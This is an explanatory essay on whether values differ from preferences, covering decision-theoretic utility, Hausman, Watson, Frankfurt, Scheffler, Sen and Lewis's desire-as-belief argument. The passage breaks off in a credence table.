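# Preferences and Values: Whether They Differ and How to Model What People Care About

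## What do "preference", "utility" and "value" mean?

Economists and decision theorists describe what a person cares about by how she ranks options. If she ranks one option above another, they say she prefers it. They often assign the options numbers, called utilities, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. In everyday life, people talk instead about their values, meaning the things they think important and the standards they try to live by, such as friendship, honesty and fairness. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether values are something more than preferences or just preferences by another name. The answer bears on how a government should weigh the costs and benefits of a policy, what makes a life go well, and what a description of another person's concerns should include.

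A nurse says that friendship matters more to her than money, but she works overtime on most of her free evenings. A colleague who looks only at the rota will conclude that she prefers money to her friends, while one who listens to her will conclude the reverse and may add that she is failing to live by her values. Both could be wrong, because friendship as a whole may matter more to her than money as a whole, even if one evening's pay matters more than one dinner with friends. Similarly, someone who would give up jewellery before water still pays more for a ring than for a glass of water. Whether this explains the nurse's choices depends partly on facts about her and partly on what "preference" and "value" mean.

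### Ranking options

Suppose the nurse can spend Thursday evening working an overtime shift, having dinner with a friend, or staying at home alone. The basic relation in the theory is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that she ranks A at least as high as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses it to define two further relations. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. She is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Indifference is therefore a judgment that the two options rank equally. If she cannot say how a shift compares with a dinner, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, so she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

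Two conditions turn such comparisons into a ranking:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view on how two very different goods compare. Transitivity has more defenders, and their best-known argument is the money pump. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she likes better. Starting with A, she pays ten cents to exchange it for C, ten more to exchange C for B, and another ten to get A back. She then has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. A critic can reject two assumptions in this argument, that her preferences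 over stamps combine with money in this simple way and that she would always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already paid.

Ordinary people also violate transitivity without being obviously foolish. Suppose someone who likes her coffee unsweetened is given a thousand cups, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The example is good evidence that people's actual rankings are not perfectly transitive, but weaker evidence about what rationality requires, because the violation arises from her inability to tell neighbouring cups apart.

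### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose the nurse's ranking of her three evenings is complete and transitive: overtime ≻ dinner ≻ home. We can then give the evenings numbers that rise with the ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1. A utility function is an assignment of this kind, with u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so numbers cannot represent two options that a person does not rank against each other. Transitivity is necessary because no three numbers can each be larger than the next in a circle, so numbers cannot represent the stamp collector's preferences.

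The numbers 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced with 9, 4 and 1, or with 1000, 2 and −7, because each set puts the evenings in the same order, and the order is the only information in it. Economists call utility of this kind ordinal. It would be a mistake to infer from 1000, 2 and −7 that the nurse loves overtime, or to average ordinal utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble offers even chances of outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5. The second gamble now has the higher average, although nothing about the person has changed.

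To learn how much the nurse prefers one evening to another, a researcher has to ask more than which she prefers, and the usual questions involve chance. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its standard form in 1944. The researcher sets the utility of her lowest option, home, at 0 and that of her highest, overtime, at 1. The researcher then offers her a choice between dinner for certain and a lottery that yields overtime with probability p and an evening at home otherwise, and varies p until she is indifferent. If this happens at p = 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery (the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities) is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so dinner also has a utility of 3/4. A different nurse with the same ranking might be indifferent at p = 1/10, which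 would give dinner a utility of 1/10. The two nurses might fill in identical rotas, even though the first finds dinner nearly as attractive as the shift and the second finds it barely better than staying in.

This procedure takes for granted that people rank lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences make that assumption true. They applied completeness and transitivity to lotteries and added two conditions:

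- Continuity: if C ≽ B and B ≽ A, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes comes exactly level with B.
- Independence: if B ≽ A, then a lottery that yields B with probability p and C otherwise ranks at least as high as one that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C and p may be.

According to their theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. With a = 4 and b = 1, the nurse's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 become 1, 4 and 5, and dinner is still three quarters of the way from the lowest utility to the highest.

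Temperature works similarly. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but if Tuesday's rise was twice Monday's on one scale, it was twice Monday's on the other. Saying that the shift has "five times the utility" of an evening at home is meaningless, because changing the zero changes the ratio. The nurse's number for dinner also can't be compared with her friend's, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

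Independence has a famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version there are a hundred numbered tickets. A person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The next choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people now go for the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. Striking out the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 either way, the preference for the certain sum implies

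0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0),

and the other preference implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are irrational, some that independence is too strict, and some that the description of the outcomes has left out something that matters to the chooser, such as the pain of ending up with nothing when $2,400 was there for the taking.

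### Why nobody seeks utility

In the modern theory, utility represents how a person ranks her options, not an inner satisfaction she gets from them. If a nurse prefers overtime, economists assign it more utility because she prefers it. "She maximises utility" therefore means only that she chooses what she ranks highest, which can be as true of a woman who gives her wages away as of a miser. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024) warns against thinking of utility as something people desire or accumulate.

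The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames much confusion on economists who use "utility" both for the number that represents a person's preferences and for how well off she is. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who remarked in 1951 that one could replace the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale by its square and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected value of the square root. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem picks out a convenient scale for describing choice under risk, and Arrow saw no special ethical significance in that scale. John Harsanyi, another economist, disagreed and took these utilities to express how important people's various needs and interests are to them.

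Broome tests that reading with a gamble. If utility measured a person's good, then one unit of benefit for certain would be just as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. But the certain unit is quite plausibly better. Broome allows that Harsanyi could have made a stronger argument, but no such argument follows from the word "utility" or from the theorem alone.

Palacio-Vera (2025) recounts in *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics* that Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1780 that mankind lives under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and that William Stanley Jevons built a mathematical economics on that principle in 1871. For both, utility was a quantity of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure it accurately and that economists should settle for the order in which people rank things. In 1934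 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for a theory of demand that used only rankings. Four years later Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to the mind. Most economists have not followed his proposal strictly, and it has been tested and disputed. Hands argues in *The Road to Rationalization* that economists made each of these changes partly to bring the theory closer to what they could observe, but never agreed on its empirical content.

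### Four things "preference" can mean

"The nurse prefers overtime to dinner" might mean that she chooses the shift when she knows she can have either. It might mean that she enjoys the shift more, which is probably false, since few people enjoy a hospital ward more than a meal with a friend. It might mean that she expects the shift to leave her better off. Or it might mean that she ranks the shift higher overall, after considering the pay, the tiredness, her friend's feelings, the short-staffed ward and anything else she thinks is relevant.

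Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, calls this last kind of ranking a total comparative evaluation. He contrasts it with partial evaluations, which rank options in a single respect. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. She would have to settle that conflict before she had a total ranking.

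Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, wrote in 1977 that economists use "preference" for both expected advantage and choice, and he thought it healthy to use several concepts. Hausman wants only one, and rejects both of these. He argues that preference is not expected advantage because a voter can prefer that one party win the Senate while knowing that the result will make no difference to her own life. He uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to argue that preference is not choice either. Romeo takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet, who is alive, but he does not prefer death to life with her, because he does not know that life with her is possible. *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of Hausman's book, singles out this example. Likewise, if a nurse signs up for a shift because she wrongly believes that her friend is out of town, her choice does not show that she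 prefers working to seeing her friend.

Hausman reaches his own definition by asking what preferences would have to be like for the economists' standard model to be even roughly true of them. He finds five axioms in the model, although textbooks usually state only completeness and transitivity as such:

1. Completeness: the agent ranks any two options, or holds them level.
2. Transitivity: her rankings chain together, as defined above.
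3. Context independence: her ranking of two options does not vary with the circumstances or with what else is on offer.
4. Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
5. Choice determination: she never chooses an option while preferring another that she knows she could have.

The choice determination axiom is the main reason for treating preferences as total, comparative and subjective rankings. Suppose the nurse's preferences covered only pay and enjoyment, while loyalty to her ward moved her separately. She would sometimes choose a shift she ranked below dinner, and the axiom would be false. If preferences are to settle what she does, given her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, her ranking must already include everything else that moves her, including loyalty. That makes the ranking total. It is comparative because the axioms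 concern pairs of options, and merely wanting things does not rank them. It is subjective because she ranks the options as she understands them.

If preferences must be independent of context, then strictly speaking she has no fixed preference between "overtime" and "dinner", because which she would rather do depends on how she slept, whether the rent is due and whether it is her friend's birthday. The options would have to be complete states of the world, with all such details filled in.

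Nobody has a complete ranking of those, and Hausman doesn't claim otherwise. He treats the axioms as idealisations that are tolerable when someone is comparing a few cars but hopeless across everything a person might ever face. He also allows that parts of a total ranking may rest on ignorance or whim. Angner (2018) argues in *What Preferences Really Are* that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of this sort. The objection has force if Hausman means that economists must picture people weighing reasons one by one. Hausman replies that he means only that whatever influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the ranking. On that reading, the definition is a workable rule for classifying influences on choice, but it limits how we can explain those choices. The nurse's regard for friendship is already part of her preference for overtime, so nobody who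 adopts the rule can explain her evenings by a conflict between her preferences and her values.

### Three things "value" can mean

When the nurse says that friendship matters more to her than money, she may be describing her values, which are the ends and standards that she cares about for their own sake and uses to judge her options, including those she has already taken. She may instead mean that friendship is the better thing for anyone, whether or not they see it. That is a claim about value in the sense of goodness, and she could be mistaken about it in a way that she could hardly be mistaken about what she herself cares about.

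In the third sense, used by people who build models, a value is a number. The number can measure different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "value" for how desirable an option is according to the agent, so the value of dinner to this nurse is 3/4. Economists who assess policies use a "social welfare function", a formula that takes in each person's utility and gives a number meant to measure how good the whole situation is. Broome remarks that one could equally call it a value function.

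Logicians use the same symbols for "she prefers A to B" and "A is better than B", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two relations do not seem to differ in their formal properties. A reader who sees A ≻ B has to tell from the surrounding text whether it means that someone prefers A to B or that A is better than B.

The question of whether values can be distinguished from preferences therefore combines three questions. The first, about the mind, is whether valuing friendship is a different attitude from ranking it highly, with its own feelings and its own standards of success and failure. The second, about goodness, is whether friendship is good because people prefer it, or whether people prefer it, when they are thinking well, because it is good. The third, about models, is whether a description of the nurse that contains her complete ranking of options still needs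 a separate entry for her values. Values could differ from preferences in one of these senses and not in another. Someone could hold that valuing is a distinct attitude and that goodness does not depend on anyone's preferences, and still predict how the nurse spends her evenings from her ranking alone.

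## Is valuing something different from preferring it?

If valuing is a separate attitude, people should sometimes want something, and even act on that desire, while seeing no good in it. In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson gives two examples. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing humiliatingly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both see no good at all in the act, rather than some good that other considerations outweigh.

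Urges like these pass in seconds, but Watson thinks a person can be just as estranged from a lasting desire. He contrasts a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a man who has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him. If both abstain, the second man thinks he has given up something of value, while the first thinks he has lost nothing. A more familiar mismatch is one of degree. Someone may see some value in a third glass of wine and more value in being fit for work the next day, yet want the wine more.

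### Watson's two systems

Watson explains these cases by arguing that human motives have more than one source. On the view he associates with Hume, desires supply the ends and reason works out how to reach them. In the terms of decision theory, reason calculates probabilities and expected utilities but does not determine the utilities that go into the calculation. On Plato's view, reason also judges which outcomes are worth having, and those judgments move people to act. Hunger, lust, anger and fear also move people, regardless of what they judge worth having. Knowing what someone wants is not enough to identify the source of the want, since a woman may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating, or because she thinks she ought to be well nourished.

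Watson distinguishes a person's "valuational system", the considerations that combine with her beliefs to yield her all-things-considered judgments about what to do, from her "motivational system", the considerations that actually move her. Her values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The two systems must overlap a good deal, because we would stop believing that someone valued friendship if it never inclined her to do anything. But a person can also be moved to act against her own judgment about what to do, and Watson uses this to explain how some actions, such as a kleptomaniac's thefts, can be intentional and yet unfree.

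Watson accepts that people can value something partly because they have an appetite for it. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced meals and eliminated hunger. Conscience, however, can move someone toward something he doesn't value. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wicked may still recoil from it when he sees no justification for staying married. He feels guilty and uses moral language, but on Watson's account he does not value staying married.

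Watson admitted in 1987 that his essay had conflated valuing something with judging it good, and that judging something good is not always connected with motivation. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, cites this concession and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example that a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being invested in them. A person can in principle judge any number of things good, but she has limited time and feeling to give them.

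### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt had drawn the distinction differently in a 1971 essay, which Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprints. Besides wanting things, people want to have certain desires and to be rid of others. Frankfurt calls these wants second-order desires. A person who wants a particular desire to actually move her to act has what he calls a second-order volition.

Frankfurt's best-known illustration is three addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. The "wanton" addict may have the same two desires, but he has no view about which of them should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to restore his craving if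 it began to fade. All three take the drug, but only the unwilling addict can say, in Frankfurt's words, that the force moving him to take it is a force other than his own.

Some real addicts are unwilling addicts. In *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?*, Flanagan writes of his own addiction that he wanted not to use, sincerely said so to himself, his family and mental health professionals, and still used again and again. Savulescu and Foddy are more sceptical in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*. They treat addictive desires as strong, regular appetites and hold that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. Their caution is reasonable when an addict is talking to a doctor or a judge, because he then has reasons to say he wants to stop even if he doesn't, but it is harder to apply to what he tells himself.

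David Lewis used the same structure to define valuing something as desiring to desire it. In his example, an addict desires a drugged daze but wishes he didn't, so he doesn't value it. He does value an ordinary state of mind, which he doesn't desire but wants to desire.

According to Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He therefore needed to define valuing without mentioning value, and defining it as believing something valuable would have been circular. The theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, but leaves open how many people "we" includes. Lewis wanted the broadest reading he could defend, which would be all mankind if possible, otherwise nearly everyone nowadays, and if necessary only himself. He denied that different things would have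 been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

One of Frankfurt's examples is a problem for Lewis's definition. A physician who treats addicts wants to feel a desire for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he does not want to take it or be moved to take it. He desires to desire the drug, yet it would be odd to conclude that he values it. Lewis's defenders can reply that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake, and the physician wants it only as a means. This reply handles the example but leaves open the larger question of why a desire should count for more because it is a desire for another desire.

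### Do higher-order desires have any authority?

Watson objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. If a man can be a wanton about his craving and his aversion, he can be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and not care which of them wins. Third- or fourth-order desires only repeat the problem. Frankfurt himself allowed that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake.

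Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He held that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying herself "decisively" with one of her desires, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly insist that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson replied that if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any higher, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the commitment itself ends the regress, and it might as well be a commitment to a course of action, with no second-order desire involved.

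In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared a person who stops questioning her desires to someone checking a sum. After getting the same result two or three times, she stops. She could go on forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident of the answer. The comparison helps with the regress, but someone checking a sum is checking whether the answer is right. If a person reviewing her desires is also checking them against a standard, that standard seems to be a judgment about what is worth doing, as Watson had said. Frankfurt later proposed that identifying with a desire requires only being satisfied with it, meaning having no interest in changing. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that depression or exhaustion can also leave someone with no interest in changing.

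Watson argues instead that people first judge what is worth doing, and their desires about their own desires follow from that judgment. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which desire they want to act on. A woman who judges that she should stop drinking will, as a result, also want her desire to stop to be effective. Watson thinks evaluations have a standing that mere desires lack, because nobody can coherently step back from all of their evaluations at once. A person can disown one set of ends only from the standpoint of another.

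This shows that a person needs some standpoint, but not that her standpoint is her own in any deeper sense. Watson concedes this in his introduction to the 1982 anthology. The conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions, and he notes that the difficulty applies equally to his own account.

### Valuing as feeling, belief and reasons together

Both Watson's account and Frankfurt's explain valuing mainly by its role in motivation. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks this leaves out too much. In *The Afterlife* (2012), Scheffler describes valuing as a "complex syndrome" with at least four elements. Applied to the nurse's friendship, they are:

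- a belief that her friendship is valuable;
- a susceptibility to a range of emotions about it, such as pleasure when her friend rings and worry when she is ill;
- a disposition to experience these emotions as merited;
- a disposition to treat facts about the friendship, such as her friend's birthday, as reasons for action when they are relevant.

A thought experiment from Scheffler shows how the elements of valuing change together. He imagines that you know you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He conjectures that many projects, such as cancer research, would come to matter less to us. We would see weaker reasons to pursue them, feel less eager about them and less disappointed by setbacks, and be less confident that they were worthwhile. He also thinks that few of us would weigh the end of friendship and joy against the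 end of torture and misery to decide whether the collision was bad on balance. We would simply be dismayed, because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. He admits that these are guesses about how people would react, but they fit how people respond to ordinary losses.

Scheffler's claim is only about the attitude of valuing. In *death afterlife justice and value*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he says he has not tried to explain what it is for something to have value, and that his account is compatible with a range of views on that.

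Kubala accepts most of the syndrome but denies that it requires the belief. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless. Living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs, learns about the players and is dejected when Germany loses the final. He isn't ashamed of any of this, and he still says, when asked, that following football is not a worthy pursuit. One could object that he values only the excitement in the city, but that would be hard to maintain if he went on watching after the tournament. One could also object that he believes deep down that football is valuable. Kubala replies that the only evidence for such a belief would be Rafael's feelings and motives, so these would at least come first in the explanation.

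The weak point is the claim that Rafael experiences his dejection as merited. If nothing worth having was lost, it is not obvious what merits the dejection. Kubala says the cancellation of a trashy television programme could seem to merit sadness simply because he is emotionally vulnerable to it, but that sounds more like an explanation of the sadness than a justification. Even so, people care unapologetically about things they would not defend, and anyone who denies that this is valuing should say what it is.

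In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson doubts that valuing is a single attitude. People respect, love, admire and use things, and each of these ways of valuing has its own standards. The philosopher Adrian Piper discusses Anderson's view in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, using the example of loving parents, who feel proud when their children achieve something and alarmed when the children are in danger. A parent who felt the pride without the alarm would be failing at love, however highly he ranked his children. Similarly, a nurse may love her friend, respect her patients and merely use her overtime pay. If she visited her friend only for as long as the visits were entertaining, she would be treating the friend as something to use, which is an appropriate way to treat her pay.

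On this view, it is a mistake to ask only how much someone values a thing, because that leaves out the way she values it. Rossi and colleagues go further and identify valuing something with having a sentiment towards it, so that there are as many ways of valuing as types of sentiment.

### Sen on commitment

*Rational Fools*, a 1977 essay by the economist Amartya Sen, also argues that one ranking cannot capture everything people care about. Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about others. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, he calls this sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls this commitment. Acting from sympathy can serve your own welfare, since relieving someone else's pain relieves yours. Acting from commitment, in the central case, means choosing something you believe will leave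 you worse off than an available alternative. Sen also counts an act as commitment when it happens to be best for you, as long as you would still have done it in some circumstances where it wasn't.

He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, then complains when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The reply works if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. But if he would have taken it out of politeness, he wanted the large apple and has reason to complain.

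Sen argued that commitment breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them. Standard theory uses one preference ordering to describe a person's choices, represent her interests and welfare, and summarise her view of what should be done. Sen called someone for whom a single ordering really did all of this a "rational fool". He thought the point mattered in practice because elections, public goods and ordinary diligence at work all depend on people who do not calculate their own advantage each time.

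He proposed describing a person with several rankings of actions. One represents her welfare, a second her interests with sympathy left out, and a third her actual choices. She can then rank these rankings, along with others she does not have, by how moral it would be to act on them. This meta-ranking can represent a wish like "I wish I liked vegetarian food more", which a ranking of meals cannot.

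Sen also applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two nurses can each cover their share of unpopular night shifts or dodge them. Each ranks the outcomes in this way:

I dodge and she covers ≻ we both cover ≻ we both dodge ≻ I cover and she dodges.

Each nurse does better by dodging, whatever her colleague does. So both dodge, although both would prefer that both covered. If each instead acts as if she ranked "we both cover" first, and trusts the other to do the same, both will cover, and each will get a better outcome even by her original ranking. A nurse can therefore have one ranking, act on another, and judge the second to be the better one to act on. Calling all three facts "her preference" would obscure how they are related.

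### The case for preference alone

Many economists and some philosophers think that preference can cover all of this if we define it broadly enough. Hausman's total comparative evaluation includes moral commitments, so a person who gives up her own advantage for a principle prefers to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines preference just as broadly in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full a future life she might lead, and to say which she prefers or that she is indifferent. Preferences in this sense are "all-encompassing" and cover everything she might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. Russell wants machines to serve human preferences, so he has good reason to include everything people care about.

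David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) keeps the word "value" but defines it as a measure of considered preference. A preference is considered if the person's choices agree with what she says she prefers, and if the preference is stable under experience and reflection. This definition is stricter than "value is whatever people choose". If the nurse says she would rather see her friend but keeps signing up for overtime, she does not yet have a considered preference between the two for value to measure. Gauthier does not need a separate attitude of valuing, only preferences that meet these two conditions.

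An advantage of the broad view is that anyone who uses it to describe a person's concerns must put all of them, including her principles, into one comparison and say what she would give up for what. Watson's valuational system also requires this comparison, since it yields judgments about what to do all things considered. Watson himself notes that when we speak of what a person wants most, we may be talking about her strongest desire or about the thing she values above all else, and he connects the second meaning with "ranking order or preference". Much of his argument is against equating valuing with desire, and someone who equates valuing with a considered ranking can accept most of his examples.

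### What a ranking leaves unsaid

Suppose a man has promised to help his cousin move house on Saturday. When the day comes, he would much rather be sailing, but he goes and carries boxes. Sen would say that he acts against his preference out of commitment, while Hausman would say that he prefers keeping the promise. They agree that he would have enjoyed sailing more, that the promise moved him and that he would do the same again. They disagree about what to call a "preference", and either usage is harmless if the speaker is consistent.

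The unwilling addict is harder to redescribe. By Hausman's choice determination axiom, people never knowingly pass up an option they prefer. If the axiom holds of this addict, and abstaining was open to him, then he prefers taking the drug, and so does the willing addict. The ranking that predicts what they do has lost the difference between them. One could say instead that the axiom is false of the unwilling addict and that he really prefers to abstain. But then his preference no longer explains what he does, and something else has to. Preference has become Watson's valuational system, with a motivational system beside it under another name. (Frankfurt makes the craving irresistible, so one might also say that abstaining was never open to the addict. This saves the axiom, but his drug-taking then tells us nothing about his ranking.)

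A defender of preference can give a better reply by widening the set of options to include the addicts' own desires. If each addict were offered a pill that painlessly removed the craving, the unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse it. The wanton has no view about what should move him, though he might take the pill to save money. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed in 1974 how to write such attitudes in the ordinary notation. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer having the opposite preference. On this approach, second-order desires and Sen's meta-rankings are preferences about unusual objects. This seems right but incomplete, and it shows that a broad ranking holds much more information than a record of who took the drug.

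However, the ranking doesn't identify which preferences reflect a person's values. An addict may take the pill because he thinks the drug has ruined his life, or because the craving is uncomfortable and he has run out of money. Watson noticed that any desire can give a person a reason to get rid of it, and that cold showers or tranquillisers would serve that purpose as well as satisfying the desire. Asking whether the addict would still take the pill if the drug were free and the craving pleasant might separate the two cases. But whoever chooses that question has already distinguished what a person stands by from what merely moves him, and is using the ranking as evidence about that distinction.

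The same is true of promises. Suppose a second man also spends Saturday carrying boxes and ranks the day's options the same way as the first. The first man thinks he owes his cousin the help and would deserve to feel guilty if he went sailing. The second regards his guilt as a leftover from a strict upbringing, much as Watson's unhappy husband regards his horror of divorce, and helps only because the guilt would spoil the sailing. If the cousin releases them from the promise, both go sailing. If instead a friend offers to talk them out of feeling guilty, the second man has every reason to accept, while the first will think the friend has misunderstood the problem.

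For the nurse, an observer would need to know how she feels about the evenings she misses. Her utility for dinner might be 3/4 whether she loves her friend or only finds her good company. If she only finds her good company, an equally amusing evening with someone else would replace a missed dinner without any sense of loss. If she loves her friend, no other dinner makes up for missing this one, and she may feel that she has let her friend down even when she was right to take the shift.

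## Can a preference be a belief about what is good?

People tend to want what they judge to be good, and to want it more the better they judge it to be. If a perfectly rational person's wants always matched these judgments, you could work out her preferences from her beliefs alone, including her beliefs about what is good. In 1988 David Lewis expressed this match as an equation and tried to prove that no rational person could keep satisfying it as she learned new things.

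### Hume's division between belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1996) reads "reason" as the faculty that regulates belief and "passions" as desires of every kind, including calm ones. On this view, no belief requires a rational person to desire anything.

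In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) describes a case that Hume's opponents could use against him. A philosophy department must hire either Neiss, your affable and fair-minded old friend, or Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have overruled your desires. Lewis answers that you also desired to hire the best candidate. That desire was "cold", with none of the enthusiasm you felt for Neiss's company, but cold desires also move people to act.

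This protects Hume but doesn't explain why the cold desire should always accompany the belief. Perhaps rationality requires the two to match. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that even a follower of Hume can accept this, because irrational people's beliefs and desires may still fail to match. Someone who thinks that "good" only means "would satisfy my considered desires" can accept it too. Lewis's proof therefore threatens a wider group than he supposed. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, discusses Alex Gregory's bolder view that desires are a kind of normative belief.

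### Credence and desirability

Suppose the nurse's hospital is considering twelve-hour shifts, and let A be the proposition that it introduces them. Her credence in A, written C(A), is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Her conditional credence C(B|A) is her confidence in B supposing that A is true, and equals C(A and B) divided by C(A). Under the rule called conditionalisation, when she learns A and nothing else, her new credence in B should equal her old C(B|A). If she was 80 per cent confident that nurses would resign, supposing the long shifts came in, she should become 80 per cent confident that they will resign when she learns that the shifts are coming.

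Richard Jeffrey extended expected utility to propositions in general, whether or not the person can do anything about them. To find the desirability of A, written V(A), we divide the ways things might go into separate possibilities S₁, S₂ and so on, and average over them:

V(A) = C(S₁|A)·V(A and S₁) + C(S₂|A)·V(A and S₂) + …

If the nurse has dinner with her friend, there is a 3/4 chance that the friend will be cheerful and a 1/4 chance that the friend will be miserable. The evening would be worth 0.9 to the nurse in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so dinner has a desirability of 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.75. On the usual interpretation, the desirability V(A) measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true.

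### Lewis's refutation

Let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. Lewis at first ignores degrees of goodness and measures desirability from 0 to 1, so the thesis becomes V(A) = C(A°). If the nurse is 50 per cent confident that long shifts would be good, she desires them to degree 1/2. The argument then runs as follows, with V_A for her desirabilities after learning A:

1. The thesis holds before she learns A, so V(A) = C(A°).
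2. It also holds afterwards, when her credence in A° is C(A°|A), so V_A(A) = C(A°|A).
3. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is, so V_A(A) = V(A). This premise is called Invariance.
4. Therefore C(A°|A) = C(A°), which means that A and A° are independent: supposing A true makes her neither more nor less confident that A is good.

Independence might hold at the start, but it must still hold after whatever she learns. Suppose she gives A and A° credence 1/2 each and they are independent, so that each of the four combinations has credence 1/4. A well-informed colleague then tells her that either the long shifts are coming or they would be good. This rules out the combination in which A and A° are both false, and conditionalisation gives the other three credence 1/3 each. The last column of the table shows the result if the colleague instead says that the hospital is not going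 to make a good change here, which rules out A and A° both being true.

| | At the start | After "A or A°" | After "not both A and A°" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A true, not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A false, would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A false, would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C(A°\|A) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

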